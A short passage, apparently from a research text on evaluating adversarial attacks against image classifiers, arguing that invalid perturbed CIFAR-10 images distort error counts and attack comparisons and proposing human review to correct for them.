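Invalid pictures, whose original label no longer fits, already make up 28% of the errors of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, and the share will probably grow as models improve. They can also distort comparisons between attacks, since a new attack that beats an old one by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 leads by only ten pictures. A tester can show people the pictures on which only one of the two attacks succeeds, mixed with clean ones, and report how much of the lead remains after removing the invalid ones.
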